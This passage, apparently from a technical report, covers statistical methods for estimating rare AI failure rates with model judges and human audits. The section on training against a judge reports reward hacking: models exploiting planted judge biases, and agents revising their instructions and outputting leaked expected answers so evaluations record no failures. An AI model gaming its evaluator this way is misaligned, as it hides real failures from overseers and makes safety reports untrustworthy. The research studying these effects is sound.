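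The paper doesn't compare these methods with using human votes alone. For a win rate near 50%, the ordinary formula gives a 90% interval about 24 to 26 points wide from the same number of human votes. PPI++ was clearly the best way to use these judges, but using them doesn't seem to have reduced the number of human labels needed. All the true rates in the paper's simulations were between 10% and 90%, so the simulations don't test the methods on rare failures.

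### Why most judges can at most halve the work

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when the evaluator samples outputs at random, no unbiased method can make m human labels worth more than m/(1 − ρ²) human labels, however many labels the judge adds. They also prove that if the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the system succeeds, then ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

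For a judge with J above zero, a short argument shows why:

- If the judge makes at least as many errors as the system has failures, then f(1 − θ) + (1 − s)θ ≥ θ. Subtracting (1 − s)θ from both sides leaves f(1 − θ) ≥ sθ. The judge therefore raises at least as many false alarms as it catches failures, and at most half of its marks are right.
- The best weight λ* is the share of failures among marked outputs minus the share among unmarked ones, so it is at most one half.
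- Multiplying out the formulas gives ρ² = λ*J. Since J is at most 1, ρ² is at most one half.

Dorner and colleagues consider new, highly capable models, which probably do a task better than the older models that judge them. They assume that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. If judging is much easier, for example because the judge has the solution or special training, the judge can make fewer errors than the system and the limit doesn't apply. A judge that makes ε times as many errors as the system can make each human label worth up to 2/ε labels, so a judge with half as many errors could reduce the number of human labels needed by up to three quarters.

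When failures are rare, the limit applies to far more than new models, because the condition compares how often the judge errs with how often the system fails, not how able they are. In the example, the judge agrees with people on 97.8% of outputs, but the limit still applies because the system succeeds on 99%. If the system failed once in 1,000 outputs, a judge would need to be wrong less than once in 1,000 to avoid the limit. GPT-5, the most accurate judge in Pombal and colleagues' experiment with programs, was right 97% of the time.

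High agreement between a judge and the human labels doesn't guarantee that the judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. If a system fails 1% of the time, a judge that marks a random 1% of outputs as failures agrees with the human labels 98% of the time. Its recorded failure rate is also correct on average. But its marks are uncorrelated with the actual failures, and the evaluator can't know that the rate is correct without estimating θ from the human labels.

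In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on a multiple-choice knowledge test and on comparisons of chatbot answers, the possible saving was often well below a factor of two. With yes-or-no labels, it exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge report a probability instead increased the saving in every case on the knowledge test, but it stayed below a factor of two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

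### Audits that contain no failures

The intervals so far rely on the same normal approximation as Feng and colleagues' test, which is unreliable when an audit contains few failures. If a system fails 1% of the time, 37% of audits of 100 outputs contain no failure. The human labels in such an audit are all zero, so their covariance with the judge's labels is zero and PPI++ sets λ to zero. The estimate and its standard error are then both zero, and the "95% interval" is the single point zero. Since this happens in 37% of audits, the interval contains the true rate at most 63% of the time. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic show that PPI++ is essentially never worse than human labels alone in large samples, but that doesn't help here because the normal interval from human labels alone is also the single point zero.

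The bootstrap, another common method, resamples the audit with replacement many times to see how much the estimate varies. If the audit contains no failures, neither does any resample, and the interval collapses to zero. To prevent this, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) suggests adding one or two imaginary successes and as many imaginary failures before the bootstrap, but its simulations don't cover failure rates below 5%. For a system that fails once in 1,000 outputs, adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to an audit of 100 outputs with no failures puts the estimate near 1%, ten times too high.

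An evaluator can avoid the normal approximation altogether. Angelopoulos and colleagues' main theorem allows any valid interval for the judge's recorded rate and any valid interval for its average error, provided that their tolerated errors add up to the total. Such an interval is called *non-asymptotic*, because it holds at every sample size and not only in the limit of large ones. For yes-or-no labels, the average error has two parts, so

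θ = p + (missed failures as a share of all outputs) − (false alarms as a share of all outputs).

The evaluator can use Clopper-Pearson bounds for all three terms, allotting each a third of the 5% error. In the example with 1,000 audited outputs, p is at most 2.89%, missed failures are at most 0.77% of outputs and false alarms are at least 1.17%, so θ is at most 2.5%. Ignoring the judge would give a better guarantee, because the ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound for 10 failures in 1,000 human labels is 1.7%.

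If people find no failures among the 1,000 outputs, human labels alone give an upper bound of 0.30%. Adding a judge that marks nothing in either sample can't lower this bound. The absence of marks across 100,000 outputs shows that p is tiny, but only the 1,000 human labels limit how common missed failures are. The exact bound from a sample without marks and 20 known failures was lower because all 20 labels tested the judge on a failure, whereas a random audit uses almost all its labels on acceptable outputs.

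Intervals of this kind still require a sample size fixed in advance. If the evaluator checks the results as labels come in, each check is another chance to be misled by an unrepresentative sample, so the risk of error rises above 5%. An *always-valid* interval, also called a confidence sequence, has a 95% probability of containing the true value at every sample size simultaneously, so the evaluator can check the results and stop at any time.

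A simple way to build one is to give the k-th look an error allowance of 0.05/(k(k + 1)). The allowances are 0.025, 0.0083, 0.0042 and so on, and they add up to no more than 0.05 over any number of looks. An evaluator who looks after every 1,000 outputs and has seen no failure by the third look gets an upper bound of 0.18%, compared with 0.10% from a single planned look at 3,000 outputs. Statisticians have tighter constructions, but all those that allow early stopping give a looser bound than a single planned look.

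### Choosing which outputs people check

The judge can save more human work by helping to choose which cases people label. Dorner and colleagues' limit assumes that the human-labeled sample is random, and they name stratified sampling as one way around this limit.

In a *stratified* audit, the evaluator divides the outputs into groups, samples each group separately and weights the results by the size of the groups. Suppose the groups are the marked and unmarked outputs in the example. Marked outputs make up 2.8% of the total, so a random audit of 1,000 contains about 28 of them. But they are also the outputs about which the evaluator is least certain, since 29% of them are failures. The variance is smallest when the number of labels in each group is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its human labels:

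| Group | Share of outputs | Failures in the group | Standard deviation | Labels out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 2.8% | 28.8% | 0.45 | 222 |
| Unmarked | 97.2% | 0.2% | 0.045 | 778 |

The standard error falls to 0.18 percentage points, which would otherwise require about 3,100 randomly chosen human labels. The same judge with PPI++ and a random audit gave the equivalent of only 1,290 such labels. But Dorner and colleagues found that adding a PPI correction to a stratified sample rarely gave more than a further twofold gain when the judge was no better than the system it was judging.

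The 778 unmarked outputs contain only 1.6 missed failures on average, and in 20% of audits they contain none. In those audits, the estimate is around 0.8%, and its normal-approximation interval usually ends below the true rate of 1%. To get a guarantee, an evaluator has to use an exact bound for each group, and the bound for the unmarked group again depends on the number of human labels.

*Active sampling* gives each output its own probability of review, which is higher where the judge is unsure. The evaluator weights each label by one divided by that probability, so a failure that had a 10% chance of review counts as ten failures. The estimate is unbiased as long as no probability is zero. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, outputs that the screening judge passed had zero probability of review, so no weighting can recover the failures among them.

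When failures are rare, an unbiased estimate can still be far off in any single audit. Suppose 20 of 10,000 outputs are failures that the judge confidently calls acceptable, and each has a 1% chance of review. In 82% of audits, people review none of the 20, and the evaluator estimates that there are no missed failures. In the other 18%, each one they review counts as 100, so the estimate is at least 100, even though the average over many audits is 20. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which develops a method of this kind, reports "severe undercoverage" on a dataset of rare events and lists the problem among its open questions. An evaluator can limit the problem by setting a minimum probability of review, but people must then label more outputs that look harmless.

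### Making rare failures common enough to count

A developer can also change the model so that it fails more often, count the changed model's failures, and use that count to estimate the original model's failure rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) does this for models that developers have trained further to suppress a particular failure. In its main example, Qwen3-8B has to write code that compares two secret passwords without leaking information through how long the comparison takes. The model fails if it writes a plain equality test, and a program that parses the code labels the failures.

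The method has three steps:

1. *Amplify.* At each token, both the original model M and the safer model N assign a probability to every possible next token. The researchers take the difference of the logarithms, d = log p_M − log p_N, and sample from a mixture whose log-probabilities are log p_M + αd, plus a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. At α = −1 this is the safer model and at α = 0 the original one. Above zero, it exaggerates whatever the safety training removed.
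2. *Locate.* They need a value of α at which failures are common but their rate has not yet levelled off. To find one without any labels, they draw 128 answers at each of several values and measure how far the model's distribution has moved from the original.
3. *Estimate.* They label one batch at the chosen value. In the example, 124 of 1,024 answers failed at α = 4.5. The probabilities of these failing answers also show how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α, which gives the slope of a straight line back down to α = −1.

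In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate the researchers found by direct counting. With about 1,000 labelled answers, the method estimated failure rates as low as about one in 100,000, which can take hundreds of thousands of answers to measure by direct counting.

*Importance sampling* is an alternative to the straight line that uses the same batch. It weights each failure by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the amplified one. This was more accurate for short pieces of code that could fail in only one way. For longer functions its estimates were sometimes far off, because some kinds of failure hardly appeared in the amplified batch, which left little to reweight.

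Amplification also makes false alarms less harmful. Direct counting can't give a rate below the labeller's false-alarm rate f, however rare the failures are. In an amplified batch where 12% of answers fail, if a labeller has f = 1% and misses no failures, only about 7% of the answers it marks as failures would be false alarms. If the line is straight and f doesn't change with α, these false alarms make the slope slightly too shallow and roughly double the final estimate.

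But an estimate that is usually within a factor of three is not an upper bound with 95% confidence. The calculation assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line through a region where nobody has counted failures. Four of the 41 estimates were off by more than a factor of three. The calculation also needs the full next-token probabilities of both models, which the developer has but an outside auditor of a closed model usually doesn't. For a developer who would otherwise report zero failures in 2,000 attempts, a rough estimate of one in 100,000 is still much more informative than the 0.15% upper bound those attempts give.

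### The rate that the human raters would have recorded

In the proof that PPI is unbiased, y is the human label, so θ is the rate at which the audit's human raters would mark outputs as failures if they labelled all of them. Chen and colleagues explicitly define their target as the average human label. If raters overlook some failures or read the criterion narrowly, the corrected rate reflects the same errors.

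When human raters make errors, PPI can make an accurate judge's estimate worse. Suppose a system fails 1% of the time, the judge labels every output correctly, and the raters miss 30% of failures. In the audit, the judge marks as failures some outputs that the raters accept, and these make up 0.3% of all outputs. PPI subtracts them as false alarms, which lowers the estimate from the correct 1% to 0.7%.

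A large, consistent gap between a judge and the raters is therefore a reason to read the disputed outputs before subtracting anything. The audit already identifies these outputs, and there are few of them (22 out of 1,000 in the running example). The audit also provides estimates of s and f, so an evaluator who uses PPI++ still gets the diagnostic information that Feng and colleagues wanted from their test.

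If experts can provide more careful labels, the evaluator can treat the ordinary raters as the judge. Dorner and colleagues point out that their results apply to any cheap labeller, including poorly instructed crowdworkers. The experts would label a small random sample, and PPI++ would correct the crowdworkers' failure rate towards the experts' rate. If the crowdworkers make at least as many errors as the system has failures, their labels can at most halve the number of expert labels needed. The corrected rate would depend on the experts' mistakes and on how they read the criterion.

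## When the labeller's error rates change between the audit and the claim

An audit measures the labeller's error rates on one set of outputs, but a guarantee often covers another. The developer may have updated the system since the audit, or the model judge's provider may have updated the judge. The corrections then rely on different assumptions about what has stayed the same.

### What each correction assumes

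The Rogan-Gladen estimator needs s and f to be the same in the audit and in the new sample. Plain PPI subtracts the judge's average error, which depends on the failure rate as well as on s and f. PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels, so it needs the failure rate itself to stay the same. In practice, both versions of PPI need an audit drawn from the same distribution as the outputs the claim covers.

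Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason. An evaluator usually runs the same judge with the same prompt in the audit and in the test, so the judge plausibly flags the same share of true failures both times. The failure rate has no similar reason to stay the same. Human labels are expensive, so evaluators tend to collect them once and reuse them, while new batches of outputs come from changing systems.

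Suppose the audited outputs fail at rate θ_A and the new ones at rate θ, with the same s and f. The expected value of the PPI++ estimate is then

θ_A + λJ(θ − θ_A),

so the estimate moves only part of the way from the old rate to the new one. Take the judge with s = 0.8 and f = 2%, and an audit from a time when the system failed 1% of the time. An update raises the failure rate to 3%, and the evaluator keeps the old audit.

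| Method | What must stay the same | Expected estimate when the true rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | s and f | 3.0% |
| Plain PPI (λ = 1) | the judge's average error | 2.6% |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.29) | the distribution of outputs | 1.4% |
| Human labels alone | the failure rate | 1.0% |

With an outdated audit of 1,000 outputs, the 95% interval from PPI++ would run from about 0.9% to 2.0% and miss the true rate. Fiedler shows that setting λ to 1/J fixes this, but PPI++ then becomes the Rogan-Gladen estimator and loses the extra precision that made it the best method with a matching audit.

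Lee and colleagues' argument holds if the judge's chance of marking an output depends only on whether the output is a failure. A long failure must be as likely to get a mark as a short one, and a failure in a story as likely as one in a list. If the judge's error rates vary with such features, s and f stay the same only as long as the mix of outputs does. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on the automatic checkers that developers use in training, cites a judge that wrongly rejected 0.6% of the correct answers to the easiest quarter of the problems and 49% of those to the hardest quarter. Moving to harder problems would greatly increase f without any change to the judge.

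Lee and colleagues suggest dividing the outputs into groups, such as short and long answers, and correcting each group with its own s and f. Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures in short answers and 50% in long ones. If half of the audited failures were in short answers, s is 70%. A new version writes longer answers, and nine in ten of its failures are in long ones, so s falls to 54%. An evaluator who still divides by 0.7 reports a failure rate that is almost a quarter too low, whereas correcting short and long answers separately gives the right rate. Grouping works only for features the evaluator has thought of, and it divides the already scarce known failures among several groups.

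### Sharing one audit between two systems

Developers comparing two models may want to audit the judge on one and use the result for both. Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, with answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The true labels came from the answer key. Fiedler used a third of the questions for the audit and the rest for the test.

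On the biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's, and the 95% interval for Gemma included zero. It caught similar shares of wrong answers, 40% for Qwen and 35% for Gemma, but it marked 25% of Gemma's correct answers as wrong, compared with 1% of Qwen's. The table converts Fiedler's accuracies into failure rates. The estimates are medians of resampled data, so the differences don't always match exactly.

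| Method | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma minus Qwen (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 23.4% | 28.2% | −4.8 | |
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | 30.1% | 17.4% | +12.7 | 7.9 to 17.3 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's audit for both | 75.6% | 42.3% | +33.0 | 19.4 to 49.3 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate audits | 42.5% | 42.3% | +0.2 | −52.8 to 63.5 |
| PPI++, separate audits | 19.3% | 34.2% | −14.9 | −23.7 to −5.9 |

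Gemma was the better model, but correcting with the shared audit made it look much worse, with an interval far from zero. The correction enlarged the judge's original mistake. When both models share one f and one J, f cancels and the corrected difference is the recorded difference divided by J, which here is 12.7/0.38, or about 33 points. Dividing by J is right if the judge has shrunk a real difference, but this difference came from false alarms on Gemma's answers.

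Fiedler also derives the size of the error for a single system. If the old audit gave s₀, f₀ and J₀ and the true values are now s and f, the corrected rate is wrong by

[(s − s₀)θ + (f − f₀)(1 − θ)] / J₀.

For Gemma, the formula gives an error of about 45 points, which is most of the 52-point error in the table. Chance in the audit explains some of the rest, since the corrected rate for Qwen, which had its own audit, was also 14 points too high. More judge labels would not reduce the part the formula gives, because it doesn't depend on the sample size.

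When failures are rare, almost all of the error comes from the second term. Suppose a new system fails 1% of the time, s stays at 0.8, and f falls from 2% to 1.5%. Correcting with the old audit's values then gives an estimated failure rate of only 0.37%.

Fiedler proposes that evaluators estimate J separately for each model, report the difference ΔJ with a confidence interval, and not share an audit if that interval excludes zero. The biology questions clearly fail this check, but the mathematics questions pass it, with J at 0.40 and 0.52 and an interval for the difference that just includes zero. Even so, using the shared audit on the mathematics questions put Gemma's failure rate 8.9 points higher than the other model's (3.0 to 15.6), although the true rates were within half a point of each other. Fiedler therefore describes the check as a warning signal and does not treat a pass as proof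 that an audit can be shared.

ΔJ can also be zero when the labeller's error rates have changed enough to distort the corrected failure rate. If s rises from 80% to 81% and f from 2% to 3%, J is unchanged, but the corrected rate is 1.3 points too high. For a system that fails 1% of the time, that error is larger than the failure rate itself. The opposite change makes the corrected rate too low by the same amount. Fiedler's checklist also includes the two error rates, and an auditor of a single system should compare them before looking at J.

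A labeller can get the difference between two models' failure rates right while getting both rates wrong. On the law questions, Mistral Large recorded failure rates of 28% for Gemma and 30% for Qwen, when the true rates were 67% and 69%, but the recorded difference of 2.5 points was almost exactly right.

Separate audits remove the problem of sharing one audit across models, but they require human labels for every new model. They also don't make up for a weak judge. In the biology results, separate audits with Rogan-Gladen gave an interval more than 100 points wide, and PPI++ found the better model but exaggerated the difference threefold. In such cases, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for the estimator that gives the most favourable answer.

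### Many tries per prompt

An audit of single outputs also stops applying when the evaluator counts something else, such as prompts. Jailbreak tests often sample many outputs per prompt and count the prompt as a failure if the judge flags any of them. If false alarms are independent, they add up as they do under the any-rater rule, and a prompt with k outputs, all harmless, counts as a failure with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k. The table shows how well a judge with s = 0.8 and f = 1% labels prompts, assuming that each successful prompt produces exactly one harmful output.

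| Tries per prompt | Harmless prompts flagged | Successful prompts flagged | J for prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 80% | 0.79 |
| 10 | 10% | 82% | 0.72 |
| 100 | 63% | 93% | 0.29 |

Suppose an evaluator tests a system that never fails, sampling 100 outputs per prompt, and corrects the result with the labeller's error rates for single outputs. The labeller flags at least one output for 63% of prompts, and the correction raises that rate to (0.634 − 0.01)/0.79, or 79%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes an attack that samples up to 10,000 outputs per request. With that many samples, the labeller would flag at least one output for practically every request, even if the system never failed.

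Independent errors are the worst case here. If all the false alarms fall on the same 1% of prompts, perhaps because those prompts mention a dangerous chemical, the judge flags 1% of harmless prompts however many times the evaluator tries each one. Real judges probably fall between these two cases. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a checker's errors on eight answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53, though differences in the questions' difficulty may account for part of it. An evaluator can't work out the false-alarm rate for prompts from f alone, so people have to review all the tries for a random sample of prompts, both flagged and unflagged.

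### Training a system against its judge

Suppose a system fails 5% of the time, and its judge catches 80% of the failures and raises no false alarms. The recorded rate is 4%, and dividing by s = 0.8 gives the correct 5%. The developer then trains the system until the judge marks no failures. If training has removed every failure the judge can detect and no others, the system still fails 1% of the time, but the recorded rate is zero and dividing it by 0.8 still gives zero.

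The judge has not changed, but its sensitivity to the remaining failures is now zero. The exact bound fails in the same way. If the judge caught 16 of 20 known failures before training and marks none of 3,000 outputs afterwards, the two Clopper-Pearson bounds combine to give an upper limit of 0.22% on the failure rate at 95% confidence, less than a quarter of the true rate. A developer can produce the same result without training if the system discards every draft the judge marks and sends the first one the judge passes.

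Whether training changes s, the share of failures the judge catches, depends on why the judge misses a fifth of them. If it misses them at random, every kind of failure gets a penalty four times out of five. Training then reduces all kinds alike, s stays at about 0.8, and the old correction still works. If the judge always misses the same kind, the system gets no penalty for that kind and may learn to produce more of it. An audit that reports only s = 0.8 doesn't distinguish these cases.

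Gupta and Joshi find this distinction throughout their 58 studies and conclude that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate. In one experiment, researchers flipped the rewards for a random 40% of the questions, and a model still learned to solve 72% of the mathematics problems in a test set, compared with 76% without the flips. In another, the checker wrongly accepted any answer that contained a certain word. The model learned to use the word, and its share of correct answers fell from 86% to below 1%. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

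Researchers planted those errors, so the experiments show how training can exploit a judge's weakness, not how often ordinary judges have one. The same limit applies to Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, who gave a judge a known bias, such as a bonus for responses that praise themselves. They tracked the judge's scores with and without the bias while training a small model on the biased scores. In six of eight settings, the biased score kept climbing after the unbiased score had levelled off or begun to fall. The model began exploiting the bias after 68 to 478 training steps. In the other two settings it never did, probably because it rarely produced the rewarded behaviour by chance.

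Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested ordinary judges without planting anything. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions, using one of two judges to check each response against a list of criteria. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of each. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted how many of the criteria that the judge had newly accepted as met all three panel models rejected.

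| Training judge | Medical: new credits the panel rejected | Science: new credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These percentages cover only criteria whose label had just changed, so they are not the judge's miss rate. They could rise even if s and f stayed constant, because a larger share of new credits will be errors once real improvements run out. But an outside medical benchmark suggests that the model trained against the weak judge did deteriorate. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the weak judge's scores showed no such decline. The model trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

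The judge made mostly the same types of error throughout training, such as marking a two-part criterion as met when the response met only one part. The model had learned to produce more of the kinds of response that the judge already got wrong, so an audit before training could have found these types of error but not how common they would become.

A judge can also miss more errors as systems improve, even if none of them was trained against it. One judge in Gupta and Joshi's survey caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model and only 17% of those from a strong one. If false alarms are negligible, an evaluator who uses the weak model's audit to correct the strong model's failure rate will report a quarter of the true rate. Gupta and Joshi also say that nobody has yet directly measured how far an audit on fixed outputs understates the errors a system learns to exploit in training. Wong,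 Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a judge's accuracy before training poorly predicts how well it works during training.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a real case of the zero recorded rate in the worked example. It describes AI agents that repeatedly revised their own instructions to score better on a set of tests. On six sets of tests, runs that exploited the evaluation recorded no failures, while clean runs failed between 11% and 65% of the time. At least one agent had planned in writing to output the expected answer word for word, so the zeros came partly from leaked answers and not only from a weakness of the judge. A correction that multiplies or divides the recorded rate would have left it at zero.

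### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

After release, many companies have a model judge score their product continuously and raise an alarm if the scores fall. The judge is often another company's model, which may change without notice. A fall in the scores can then mean that the product has got worse or that the judge has become stricter. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, separates the two with a set of *anchors*, which are old outputs with human labels that never change:

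1. Before monitoring starts, people score 200 outputs, and the evaluator records the average gap between the judge's scores and theirs.
2. After every fifth new output, the current judge scores one randomly chosen anchor again.
3. If the gap moves, the judge must have changed, because nothing about the product can affect the anchors.

To test whether the gap has moved, Li bets against the claim that the judge is unchanged. Each bet starts with a stake of 1. After each anchor, the monitor multiplies the stake by 1 + λ(q − g), where g is the new gap, q is the original average and λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the score arrives. If the judge hasn't changed, g equals q on average, so the stake doesn't grow on average and the probability that it ever reaches 100, the level that triggers an alarm, is at most 1%. Five scores per output, with one bet in each direction, make ten bets, so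 the risk of a false alarm is at most 10% however long the monitoring runs.

A second set of bets tracks the product's own scores. If both alarms go off, the monitor attributes them to a change in the judge unless the anchors' alarm came more than a set number of outputs after the product's alarm. Waiting longer delays any finding that the product has changed, but makes the monitor less likely to mistake a change in the judge for a change in the product.

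Li tested the method on chatbot answers and on summaries, with 60 simulated streams of 1,200 outputs for each condition. When a newer and slightly more lenient Gemini model replaced the judge, the anchors revealed the change in all 60 streams of chatbot answers and in 50 of the 60 streams of summaries, typically after about 500 outputs. With 50 anchors and a check after every twentieth output, they revealed it in only 4 of 60 streams. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt and allowed a wait of 300 outputs, the monitor correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 streams of chatbot answers and in all 120 streams of summaries.

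The lenient judge never set off the monitor's product alarm, which is unsurprising because the alarm responds only to falling scores and a lenient judge raises them. For a safety guarantee, leniency is the dangerous change, because a judge that starts to overlook failures can hide a real decline in the product.

Li also tried what he describes as the usual industry practice, running an ordinary significance test at the 5% level after every new anchor score. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams of chatbot answers in which nothing had changed. Li's bets, like always-valid intervals, account for repeated testing.

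The recommended set-up costs about 0.64 times as much as having the strong judge score every output. Of this, 0.125 pays for a cheap judge to score every output, 0.30 for the strong judge to score a sample, and 0.20 for judging the human-labelled anchors. A version that costs 0.21 on the same scale misses most declines in the product. These figures cover only the judges' fees. Human labelling is a separate expense at the start, and people have to label the anchors again when the labelling standard goes out of date.

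Anchors reveal a change in the judge but not a change in s caused by new kinds of failure. In the training example, s falls from 0.8 to zero, but neither the anchors' alarm nor the product's alarm goes off, because the judge gives every anchor the same score as before and marks none of the system's new outputs.

Only human labels on new outputs can reveal a change in the judge's error rates, and they are expensive when failures are rare. If a system fails 1% of the time, people who label 1,000 random outputs a month will find about ten failures. Suppose the evaluator raises an alarm when the judge has caught five or fewer of the ten. The alarm will go off 3% of the time if the judge still catches 80% of failures, and 62% of the time if it now catches only 50%. For a system that fails once in 1,000 outputs, the same check takes 10,000 labels a month.

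### Auditing the final system

Most of these problems can be remedied by stopping training, freezing the judge's version, and having people label a random sample of the final system's outputs. In the training example, 1,000 such labels would contain about ten failures and give an upper bound of about 1.7%, instead of the false 0.22%. This bound holds whatever the training did to the judge. PPI++ would also give the judge's marks a weight of zero, because they no longer carry any information.

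However, the judge then no longer saves any work. If the judge misses every remaining failure, a developer needs about 3,000 human labels without a failure to claim a failure rate below 0.1%, the same number as without a judge. A developer who releases a new version every month needs about 36,000 labels a year.

A new audit doesn't help if the training has also misled the reviewers. Wen and colleagues' raters approved far more wrong answers after the model was trained than before, so a new audit by the same people would have reported an improvement that had not happened. Replacing people with stronger models may only replace the people's errors with the models' errors. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses one model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard both for training judges and for evaluating the systems trained with them, so the study would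 not count that model's mistakes as errors. A panel of models is better, but by one estimate in Gupta and Joshi's survey, nine leading judges make such similar mistakes that they are worth about two independent votes.

The criterion can also be flawed. Even with the stronger judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, judges who followed the list of criteria preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's responses covered more of the required points but were less accurate and less concise. A new audit with the same list would have confirmed the progress, however careful the reviewers were.

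The labels also lose their value if the developer uses them to make further changes. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, developers adjusted a judge's prompt until it agreed with human labels on 80% of a set of 15 cases, but it agreed on only 52% of the full set of 54. A developer who trains a system to avoid the ten failures found in an audit has a new system, and needs new outputs and new labels to make a claim about it.

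Even a perfect audit describes only the prompts people were sending when the evaluator drew the sample. After release, some users will look for requests that get harmful answers past the judge and share the ones that work. The failure rate can then rise and s can fall, even though neither the system nor the judge has changed since the audit.

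## What can be claimed with few or no trusted labels

All the corrections so far need human labels for outputs like those the claim covers. An evaluator with few or no such labels can still bound θ by assuming something about how wrong the labeller can be. The result is usually a range rather than a single estimate.

### Worst-case ranges

The simplest assumption is that at most a share e of all the labels is wrong. The recorded rate p then differs from θ by at most e, just as 95% agreement with correct reviewers puts the two rates within five percentage points of each other:

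p − e ≤ θ ≤ p + e.

θ is at the upper end if all the wrong labels are missed failures, and at the lower end if they are all false alarms. For a labeller that marks 0.2% of outputs and may be wrong on 1%, the true failure rate can be anywhere between 0 and 1.2%. If the labeller marks nothing at all, θ can still be 1%. Its labels alone therefore can't support a claim that fewer than 1% of outputs are failures, even with a million outputs.

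This argument requires no model of the errors because it uses only their number. It holds whether the wrong labels came from a tired reviewer, a filter that can't read Welsh or a dishonest contractor. Economists call the approach *partial identification* because even unlimited data, combined with the assumptions, would narrow θ only to a range.

Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski applied it to faulty data in 1995. The survey *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains that they distinguished corrupted data, in which errors may depend on the true values, from contaminated data, in which they don't. The range above is for corrupted data. A labeller produces contaminated data if it gives arbitrary labels to a random 1% of outputs and labels the rest correctly. The other 99% contain failures at the usual rate, and the labeller marks them all, so p is at least 0.99θ. With p =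 0.2%, θ is at most 0.202%, compared with 1.2% for corrupted data.

Both cases allow 1% of labels to be wrong, so the difference comes entirely from assuming that the labeller is no more likely to break down on a failure than on anything else. *Skip sequencing* (2008), a paper on questionnaire design, relates this assumption to limits on each kind of error. In the example, the assumption means that the labeller is right about at least 99% of failures and at least 99% of acceptable outputs.

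An evaluator can also assume worst cases for outputs that an audit never covered. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives an example in which the audit could not establish the judge's error rates for 20% of an AI agent's runs. Counting all of those runs as failures put the agent's success rate at 44.5%, and counting them all as successes put it at 64.5%. The true rate of 52.5% was within this range, but extrapolating from the shorter runs gave 43.1%, which was below it.

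### Separate limits on missed failures and false alarms

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that, without assumptions about the judges' errors, the failure rate θ can be anything from 0 to 100%, however many judges label each output. The judges might mark failures and acceptable outputs at the same rate, and their marks would then be compatible with any θ. Assuming that the rate is at least as high for failures doesn't help, because the two rates could still be equal.

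Numerical limits do help. If the sensitivity s is at least s_min and the false-alarm rate f is at most f_max, then

(p − f_max)/(1 − f_max) ≤ θ ≤ p/s_min,

with the range cut off at 0 and 100%. The table shows the result for a recorded rate of 3%.

| Assumption | Range for θ |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 100% |
| f at most 2% | 1.0% to 100% |
| s at least 0.6 | 0 to 5.0% |
| s at least 0.6 and f at most 2% | 1.0% to 5.0% |
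| s at least 0.6 and f at most 1% | 2.0% to 5.0% |
| s at least 0.8 and f at most 2% | 1.0% to 3.75% |

The upper end is the failure rate if every mark is a real failure and the labeller has missed as many others as the limit on s allows. The lower end is the rate if the labeller has missed nothing and raised as many false alarms as the limit on f allows. A safety claim needs only the upper end, so evidence that false alarms are rare does not strengthen it.

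These ranges treat p as known. If the 3% comes from 300 marks in 10,000 outputs, replacing p with the two ends of its 95% Clopper-Pearson interval widens the range from 1.0–5.0% to about 0.7–5.6%. A million outputs would narrow it to about 1.0–5.1%, but no number of outputs would make it narrower than 1.0–5.0%.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer show that these two assumptions can't give a tighter range for yes-or-no labels. The same assumptions can sometimes give a tighter range when the labels are graded. Suppose an evaluator runs a judge ten times on each output, and 1% of outputs get ten marks, another 10% get two, and the rest get none. The average share of runs that mark an output is again 3%. Suppose also that failures get marks in at least 60% of runs on average. If θ is 2%, at most half of the failures can have ten marks and the rest have at most two, so their average is at most 60%. A higher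 θ would push the average below 60%, so the upper end of the range falls from 5% to 2% with no further assumption.

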